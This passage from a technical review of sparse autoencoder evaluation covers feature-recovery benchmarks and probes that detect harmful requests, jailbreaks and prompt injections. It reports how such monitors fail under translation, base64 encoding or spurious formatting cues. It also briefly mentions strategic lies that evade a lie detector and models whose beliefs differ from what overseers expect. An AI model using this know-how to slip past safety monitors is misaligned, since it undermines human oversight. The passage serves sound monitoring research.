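| Design | Variance explained, 20 active latents | Recovery, 20 active latents | Variance explained, 100 active latents | Recovery, 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
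| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka comes last here, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first. They did not test TopK, but that cannot explain why Matryoshka fell behind JumpReLU and BatchTopK. The two studies also used different recovery scores and training recipes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a loss term that revives unused latents in Matryoshka SAEs, and it helped considerably when few latents were active. So a design's rank can change even when the synthetic data comes from the same generator.

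### When full recovery is possible

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out the best solution for a simplified SAE. It has no bias terms or sparsity penalty, and its encoder and decoder share the same weights. If the columns of $W$ are the planted directions and $x$ holds the true strengths, the activation is $a = Wx$ and the latents are

$$f = \max(0,\ W^\top a)$$

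In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third mostly cancel, which leaves the activation (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions then produces the latents 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

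The SAE in this example has a perfect MCC. It also reconstructs the activation perfectly, since 0.5 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.2). The reconstruction loss therefore doesn't reveal the problem.

Cui and colleagues prove that full recovery is guaranteed when features are so rare that two almost never fire together, provided that overlapping features point away from each other. For example, if only the second feature fires, with strength 1, the activation is (0, 1) and the latents are correctly 0, 1 and 0. Features are unlikely to be this rare in real models, and they aren't in the two synthetic datasets, which have 20 and 34 features active at once. TopK's 99.9% doesn't contradict the theory, because that figure counts correct directions, not correct strengths.

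### What SAEBench measures

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight proxy metrics for real language models and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. They wanted alternatives to reconstruction because an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and give no insight into the model. They confirmed that better reconstruction doesn't reliably bring better scores on the other metrics.

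Three of the eight metrics are reconstruction itself, a check for concepts that have leaked from their main latent into others, and a test of whether suppressing latents makes the model forget dangerous biology. The other five matter most here:

| Metric | How it works |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Train a linear classifier for a concept, such as French text, using only the few latents that respond to it most. The score is its accuracy. |
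| Automated interpretability | One language model describes a latent from texts that activate it. A second predicts from the description which other texts will activate it. |
| RAVEL (causal editing) | Swap some latents of "Paris" for those of "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a classifier for profession on data where gender gives the answer away, then remove the latents most associated with gender. |
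| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the latents most important for recognising one profession, and check that classifiers for other professions still work. |

SCR compares the accuracy, on balanced test data, of the biased classifier, the same classifier after the removal, and a classifier trained on balanced data.

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{removed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

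If the accuracies are 60%, 72% and 90%, the removal closes 12 points of the 30-point gap, and the score is 0.4. TPP is a simple difference, so if removing the latents for "nurse" lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 12 points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 2 points, the score is 0.10.

### SAEs with random parts

If high scores show that an SAE has learned the model's features, an SAE that can barely learn them should score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They trained some SAEs with a frozen decoder, so that each latent kept a random direction, and others with a frozen encoder, so that each latent responded to a fixed random pattern. A third kind had a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

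On each downstream metric, the best of these handicapped SAEs scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single handicapped SAE achieved all three scores. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, averaged over three runs.

| | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
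|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder did well at probing but much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, and they explained significantly more variance in all 30. "Match" therefore overstates how well the handicapped SAEs did, although many of the gaps are small.

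The handicaps are also milder than they sound, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, far above the 0.02 typical of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. However, scores fell only slightly under a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a true feature. Sparse probing fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

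Freezing the decoder matters even less for sparse probing and interpretability scores, because they depend only on when latents fire. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a good Gemma SAE among its latents and found both scores practically unchanged. Freezing the encoder is a more informative test. SAEs with frozen encoders scored 0.64 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs and 0.50 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that these SAEs have tens of thousands of latents, so a few will fit almost any concept by chance.

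Chanin also gave an SAE entirely random weights and tuned it to have the usual number of active latents. It scored 0.74 on sparse probing with five latents, compared with 0.86 for the trained SAE, and did clearly worse on every other metric tested. So the benchmarks can distinguish a trained SAE from a fully random one, but the random SAE scores high enough on sparse probing that a careless reader might mistake it for a weak but useful one.

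Causal editing has a similar problem. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. One of the Llama baselines failed completely, with no variance explained and probing accuracy at exactly 0.50, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.53. We can therefore learn very little about either SAE from near-equal editing scores on that model.

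Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap between them on each metric.

### Do the benchmarks track planted features?

Chanin used SynthSAEBench to test whether better SAEs get better benchmark scores. The 35 trained SAEs had 4,096 latents each, so Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. The remaining features served as a control, since a benchmark built on features an SAE hasn't learned shouldn't reflect the SAE's quality.

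The test also included a perfect SAE and three broken ones, two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions. The perfect SAE, which Chanin calls an oracle (unrelated to activation oracles), had 4,096 of the planted directions and returned the true strength of each feature. Its MCC and F1 were 1 by construction.

For the synthetic activations, Chanin built imitations of three SAEBench metrics:

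- **Sparse probing** became 92 yes/no questions about which features were firing. Some concerned one feature and others a combination of two or three, because a model might store the concept "letter L" as "capital L or lowercase L". The mixed questions combined a feature the SAE should have learned with one it shouldn't.
- **TPP** used 60 groups of four sibling features in place of four professions.
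- **SCR** used 9 to 12 pairs of features from different trees, with one feature in the role of profession and the other in the role of gender.

The next table shows the rank correlation between each benchmark and the MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. The settings are the number of latents the probe uses (1, 4 or 16) or the test removes (10, 100 or 500). Chanin treats 16 as the usual setting for the probe and 10 for the removal test.

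| Benchmark | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single learned features | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, mixed questions | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| TPP, learned features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, control features | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked the MCC best, with correlations from +0.55 to +0.82 on the mixed questions. With 16 latents, however, it couldn't distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones on the single-feature questions. Almost every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

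Sparse probing was also a worse guide to the F1 score, with a correlation of −0.22 for single features and 16 latents. Its classifier learns its own threshold, so a latent isn't penalized for firing too often. Chanin counts a benchmark as valid if it tracks either the MCC or the F1. That is fair for judging SAEs in general, but the F1 matters more for detection, and no benchmark in the audit tracked it well.

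Part of the positive correlation may come from sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many SAEBench scores depend strongly on the number of active latents. In Chanin's SAEs, the MCC rose gently or levelled off as more latents were active. If probing accuracy also rises with the number of active latents, MCC and probing accuracy would correlate across the 35 SAEs even if probing accuracy did not depend on how well an SAE recovered the features.

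At its usual setting, TPP had almost no correlation with the MCC and a correlation of −0.69 with the F1. It tracked quality better on the control features than on the features the SAEs were supposed to have learned, the opposite of what a benchmark should do.

At its usual setting, SCR tracked SAE quality fairly well, with a correlation of +0.65, but the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation fell to −0.31 when the test removed 50 latents and to −0.64 when it removed 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. This is probably because a good SAE needs only a few latents for gender, so removing 500 also destroys a lot of other information, possibly including the profession.

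Chanin repeated the SCR test on three variants of the synthetic data that changed how often features fire or how much their strength varies. The correlations ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, too few for even a correlation of 0.90 to be statistically significant. The exact values are therefore unreliable, but they offer no support for relying on SCR.

The audit links recovering planted features to scoring well on sparse probing, a proxy metric, but it doesn't link either one to safety work. Chanin acknowledges that a metric could pass every check and still be biased on a real language model. The audit's negative results are easier to apply, because researchers have little reason to trust TPP on a real model if it can't identify the better SAE even when the answer is known.

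### Noise in the scores

Chanin also ran each benchmark five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, one can calculate how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each is enough to tell them apart with 95% confidence:

$$\lvert \Delta \rvert^* = t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s$$

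Here $t_{0.025,\,4}$ is about 2.78. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
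| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The smallest difference in TPP scores that can be reliably detected is larger than the score itself. Sparse probing is much more precise with 113 datasets than with the original 5. By this standard, the 0.03 gap between trained and frozen SAEs on sparse probing would be too small to detect from one run of each.

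Retraining an SAE adds more noise. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs from three random seeds each and calculated 34 scores for every SAE. Only seven scores differed clearly between the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On both SCR and TPP at their usual settings, a different variant scored best for each seed. That alone proves little, because picking winners at random would give the same result 38% of the time for each metric. But researchers usually compare small changes like these, and many papers would have reported the winner from a single seed.

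The benchmarks agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 between metrics, but the correlation was 0.08 for the four similar Matryoshka SAEs. When the tests removed 500 latents, SCR and TPP scores fell during training, as if training had made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics and considers the 113-dataset version of sparse probing the most reliable in the audit.

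### Different features from the same data

Two SAEs with similar scores may contain different features. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. So an auditor who finds a latent that seems to represent deception can't assume a second training run would produce it.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap when the amount of training data varies instead of the seed. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. A latent counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference latent with cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, the shared portion was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.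 Yet reconstruction at 25 million tokens was already very close to the reference, and sparse probing results were sometimes better with less data.

Looser matches can be misleading. In one pair of latents with a cosine of around 0.5, the automatic description of the first was about medical topics, especially cancer, while the description of the second was about mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data makes two SAEs converge on the same features only if the training objective has a single best set of features and training finds it. Nothing guarantees either condition in practice.

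The 30% figure may overstate how serious the disagreement is. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the features that changed with the seed contributed little to reconstruction or prediction. Those features also fell into groups that spanned the same subspaces in every run, so a classifier that combines many latents could work equally well with the features from any run. But if an investigator reads the description of one latent and treats it as a concept in the model, the result depends on the particular run. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit reproducibility checks for that use.

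## Detecting harmful requests and other concepts

Sparse probing, the proxy metric that tracked planted features best in Chanin's audit, only ranks SAEs against each other. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests also needs to know whether the best SAE beats a linear probe trained on the raw activations. Such a probe is called dense because it can put weight on every number in the activation.

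Researchers had good reason to expect SAEs to outperform dense probes, at least on unfamiliar data. A dense probe has thousands of weights and will use any feature that separates the training examples. If the harmless examples include questions and the harmful ones are all instructions, the probe will use question marks as evidence that a request is harmless, and it will make mistakes on harmful questions. If each SAE latent matches one of the model's own concepts, such as danger or violence, a classifier limited to a few latents should use those concepts instead of punctuation, and so lose less accuracy when the data change. If recovering a model's concepts helps with safety work, detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data is one of the first tasks where the benefit should appear.

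### Google DeepMind's test

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this prediction on Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. They counted a prompt as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model would have refused. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's refusals. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words.

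Another 3,850 prompts were out of distribution, meaning they differed systematically from the training data. They came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, Smith and colleagues put the weaker ones in the training data to make the test harder. All classifiers used layer 20, which had given the most reliable results.

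The score was the AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score $s$ than a random harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{harmless}})\big)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Classifier | Familiar data | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Dense probe | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse than the dense probe | Worse than the dense probe, though sometimes close after chat tuning |
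| Up to 50 latents | Nearly perfect from about 5 to 20 latents | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | At most 0.0024 lower | 0.048 lower, or 0.039 with a chat-tuned SAE |

With enough latents, the SAE probes performed about as well as the baseline on familiar data but worse when the data changed. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

One possible explanation for why the SAEs did worse than the dense probe was that their training data was formatted as chat but contained no answers written by the chat model. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on real chats and also fine-tuned the old ones on them. Both helped about equally, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the harmful prompts themselves to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference.

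The last row of the table helps locate the problem. A probe on the reconstruction $\hat a$ computes

$$w \cdot \hat a + b = \sum_j f_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + b'$$

where $f_j$ is the value of latent $j$, $d_j$ is its direction, and $b'$ collects the constants. The sum runs over all the latents, so a limit on their number can't explain the shortfall. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent, and the loss hardly mattered until the prompts changed.

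Two features of the experiment make it hard to say how far SAEs fall short. The baseline scored 0.999, so the experiment could only show whether SAEs did worse. SAEs also helped the dense probe, because Smith and colleagues had already used SAE latents to find and remove formatting differences between the datasets that the probe might otherwise have learned.

### Harder conditions on 113 datasets

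Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for conditions in which SAEs might perform better. They collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They got most of their results on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes.

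Their main test imitates someone with several methods to choose from. That person trains five kinds of baseline, from logistic regression to a small neural network, picks the one with the best AUROC on validation data, and records its AUROC on test data. Then the person chooses again with SAE probes among the candidates. The benefit of having SAEs is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice with SAEs}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{choice without SAEs})$$

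Adding SAE probes to the options can lower the test score. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and 0.88 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. Someone who chooses by validation score will pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

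Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in four ways:

| Condition | What they changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from having SAEs |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain from having SAEs |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better on average than logistic regression |
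| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test data, such as another language | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data with wrong labels or from the old distribution would be a poor guide for choosing a method.

One failure on shifted data was easy to trace. A latent that responded to mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its description suggested that it represented the concept of a living room, but it was closer to a detector for the English phrase.

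Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence either way, because by the sample-size approximation given earlier, eight designs give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is at least about 0.85. The comparison also did not test predictive validity, since a design's release date is a poor indicator of how well it recovers planted features.

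### What a recovery score could have warned about

Smith and colleagues offer four explanations for their result and suspect that several are true. A test with planted features could reveal only some of these problems.

| Explanation | Could a recovery score reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few basic concepts | No. An SAE could recover every feature perfectly and still have no small set of latents for harmful intent. |
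| The SAE learned the relevant concepts imprecisely | Yes, especially the F1 score. |
| The SAE has no latents for some relevant concepts | Partly. The share of planted features found would reveal it, but the MCC might not. |
| Spurious cues have latents that are just as good | No. A question mark is a real feature of the text, so a better SAE represents it better too. |

The first explanation means that a probe on even a flawless SAE could do worse than a dense probe. Suppose a dense probe reaches an AUROC of 0.999 by combining 200 independent features that are all equally informative and normally distributed. The two classes are then about 4.37 standard deviations apart on the probe's score. Separation grows with the square root of the number of features, so a probe limited to 20 of them has a separation of $4.37 \times \sqrt{20/200} \approx 1.38$, which gives an AUROC of only 0.84. The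 actual SAE probes with 20 latents did much better than that on familiar data, so harmful intent was probably less spread out than in this example.

Smith and colleagues consider two versions of this explanation. The first is that a good SAE doesn't isolate harmful intent, which would be a fundamental problem for the method because the concept is so important. The second is that the label is fuzzy and depends on what the annotators considered harmful, but then it is surprising that the dense probe generalised so well. A commenter on their post raises a related possibility, that the model has its own concept, close to harmful intent but not identical, and an SAE that captures it faithfully will do worse on human labels. The commenter suggests predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

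The living-room latent fits the second explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested the fourth by asking a language model to rank latents by relevance and removing those that looked spurious. On two tasks this raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost. They concluded that spurious latents were not the main reason for the failure and that the relevant latents generalised badly.

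Both teams became less sure that good SAEs would produce the results they had predicted. Kantamneni and colleagues say that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. They propose probing models trained on board games, where the true features are known. That experiment would help show whether the SAEs failed or the prediction was wrong.

### The biology-misuse comparison

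Anthropic had reported a better result for SAEs in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic sets and one set written by humans. They max-pooled each latent, taking its highest value anywhere in the prompt, so a dangerous phrase in the middle of a long prompt can affect the classification even if the latents at the last token no longer reflect it.

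The pooled SAE classifiers did as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better, on the synthetic sets, but slightly worse on the human-written prompts. Their clearest advantage was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where the SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw one 0.90. The original prediction was about this kind of robustness. However, the SAE was trained on a lot of extra biology text, and Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

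Kantamneni and colleagues think the baseline was too weak. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations too, taking the highest value of each number separately. That makes sense for a latent with a meaning of its own, but single numbers in an activation usually have none. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(a_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{a_t \cdot q}}{\sum_u e^{a_u \cdot q}}$$

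Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ is the direction the probe detects.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. With max-pooling, they beat last-token baselines on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have access to Anthropic's data, so biology misuse may be one of the few tasks where SAEs help.

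However, the SAE classifier was no more robust to a spurious cue. In the synthetic training data, instructions about academic formatting tended to appear in harmless prompts. When Bricken and colleagues added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of the prompts harmless. The cue had its own latent, which made it easier for a person to find but didn't stop the classifier from using it.

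### Comparisons from 2026

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared the two kinds of probe on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as emails. Fomin trained each classifier on all the datasets except one and tested it on the one left out. In this test, a dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.912, compared with 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.838, although it could use all 131,072 latents.

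Although the SAE probe was less accurate overall, it was more accurate on 9 of the 17 datasets in the final comparison (Fomin had merged two). It did worst on BIPIA, a large set made up mostly of prompt injections, where it classified 26% of prompts correctly, compared with 63% for the dense probe. That dataset accounts for nearly three quarters of the difference in overall accuracy.

The order was reversed on Gemma-3-27B, where the SAE probe had an accuracy of 76.2% and the dense probe 68.3%. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the choice of threshold. Fomin's AUROC for Gemma on unseen datasets was 0.920, slightly higher than for Llama, so the dense probe may have ranked the prompts well but lost accuracy because its threshold was badly placed. Even so, the reversal is a good reason not to generalize from the Llama result.

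Fomin also measured how much a classifier relies on particular datasets. If $w_j$ is the weight of latent $j$ after training on all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A latent that matters for attacks in general should have a retention near 100%. One latent's retention fell to 3% when a single dataset was missing. If a latent with retention below 50% counts as a shortcut, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted latents were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama latents also predicted which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for raw activations at the same layer. This supports Smith and colleagues' fourth explanation, that SAEs represent spurious cues just as well as relevant ones. But removing the 14 shortcut latents on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.001, since other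 latents carried much the same information.

The near-perfect dense probe in DeepMind's experiment also looks unusual compared with more recent results. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for high-stakes conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on data similar to their training data, but all of them scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on a different dataset. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier reached about 0.96 on that dataset with a much larger model, so model size may explain part of the drop.

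A dense probe may only be detecting keywords. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing, and that classifying prompts by simple word counts worked as well. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 prompts, with alarming words in both the harmful and the harmless ones. One harmless prompt was "How can I kill a Python process?" On prompts of this kind, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the text. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, it was 0.03 to 0.20 higher, depending on the model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but weren't. DeepMind's test partly guarded against keyword detection, because some of its harmless prompts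 contained a harmful request word for word.

Dense probes are still improving, which raises the standard for SAEs. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) appends to the user's text an instruction to classify the prompt, then runs the probe. This raised AUROC by up to about 0.04 on datasets the probe had not seen. Probes trained on one model can also work on later models built from the same base. When Tsatsos reused them unchanged, AUROC fell by no more than 0.015.

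For ordinary harmful requests, a text classifier may be better than either kind of probe. In Fomin's comparison, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of them and wrongly flagged 3.0% of benign prompts, while the dense probe, at its stricter threshold, caught 64.7% and wrongly flagged 3.7%. The probe did better than LlamaGuard on jailbreaks and prompt injections. If 1,000 out of a million requests were harmful, the probe would catch 647 of them and also flag about 37,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged requests would be harmful.

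### When nobody knows what to look for

All these experiments start with a concept that somebody has already named and labelled. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs have no natural advantage with such concepts, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, on which a probe can be trained directly. They see the strength of SAEs in discovery, such as finding which concepts in a headline predict how many people will click on it.

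This is a good reason not to judge SAEs' usefulness for discovery by the probing results, but those results are still relevant. An auditor who discovers a latent for some dangerous intention will usually want to know when that intention is present, and a latent that fails in French or under a new jailbreak won't detect it reliably. The auditor could instead collect examples with the latent, label them and train a dense probe, in which case the SAE is needed only to identify the concept and help find examples.

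Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher, gave a different defence in the comments on Smith and colleagues' post. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody anticipated, and most of it to cases where people know what worries them but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might report what it believes or what it expects its human overseers to believe. If the two agree on every question people can check, no set of labels separates them, and a probe could learn either. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often if people put enough effort into creating suitable data.

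### Judging methods by what they can do

In *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability* (2025), Marks argues for testing methods on downstream tasks, meaning tasks whose goal makes no reference to interpretability, such as making a model more honest rather than finding the circuit for a behaviour. By this definition, recovering planted features isn't a downstream task either.

Marks worries that, without such tests, an apparent insight may be an illusion, or may be true but too minor to matter. Saliency maps are an example of the first problem. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but can look just as convincing for a network with random weights. Success on a practical task is evidence against both problems, provided that the method wins what Marks calls a "fair fight" against alternatives with the same data and the same access to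 the model. Marks's own work shows how hard this is. Deleting gendered words from the training texts turned out to be competitive with a method Marks had helped develop for removing the influence of gender from a classifier of professions.

Google DeepMind's team adopted this approach as its general policy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a safety goal, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first. They had spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations with few latents, but they say it was never clear what a lower reconstruction error meant for anything they cared about. They learned far more from the harmful-intent test. They still consider SAEs a powerful tool for discovery and mention a study in which SAEs made better classifiers for personal data, though not on English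 text alone.

They hold work on toy models and specially built model organisms to a higher standard because the findings may reflect quirks of an artificial setting. But they approve of a planted test in which investigators had to uncover a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model, because it measures understanding directly.

A practical task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could get a perfect benchmark score and still miss every strategic lie. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue both better scores and understanding, because work on scores ends up replacing work on understanding. That seems too strong, since Kantamneni and colleagues investigated a poor score and discovered that the living-room latent depended on English.

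In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of understanding networks completely. Gao argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works, because otherwise they can't tell when it will stop working. Gao also argues that practical tasks aren't the only source of feedback. For instance, researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from the explanations of its features and measure how much the model's performance suffers. According to Gao, every method currently scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones and make them stricter over time.

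Gao's tests could show when a method relies on information the model doesn't use, a problem that detection tasks can miss. But like recovery scores, the tests would need to be checked against real tasks before anyone used them to choose a monitor for harmful requests.

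## Changing model behaviour: steering against prompting

A direction that recognises a concept well can be enough to monitor for harmful requests but poor for steering, which has to change what the model writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma 2. A latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately has no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The tokens that most activate a latent in layer 22 don't include "hair", but amplifying that latent by the right amount makes the model write a sentence about a girl with messy hair.

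To measure the two roles, Arad and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent after a neutral phrase ("In my experience,") and recorded the change in

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the listed token that the model ranks highest, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. They scored 100 random latents from every layer of two Gemma models. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third. Few latents had both.

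Overlapping features are another reason why detection and steering can come apart. In the earlier example, the target feature had the direction $d = (1, 0)$, the interfering feature had $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the best detector was close to $(0.8, -0.6)$. But

$$(0.8, -0.6) = 1.25\,d - 0.75\,u$$

so adding the detector to an activation strengthens the target and also weakens the other feature by more than half as much. A linear probe learns a detector of this kind.

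### How AxBench works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests detection and steering on the same concepts. It covers layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept is a short description, such as "terms related to apple trees", that a language model wrote for an SAE latent in that layer.

For every concept, GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers that include the concept and 72 answers, to different instructions, that don't. The detection test also includes hard negatives, which are texts that use related words in another sense. For the concept of apple trees, a hard negative could be a text about Apple's computers. A method scores each token, and the highest token score becomes the text's score. The detection score is the AUROC of these text scores.

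The simplest way to get a direction from the labelled texts is the difference between averages described earlier, here called difference in means (DiffMean):

$$v = \frac{1}{|T^+|} \sum_{t \in T^+} a_t \;-\; \frac{1}{|T^-|} \sum_{t \in T^-} a_t$$

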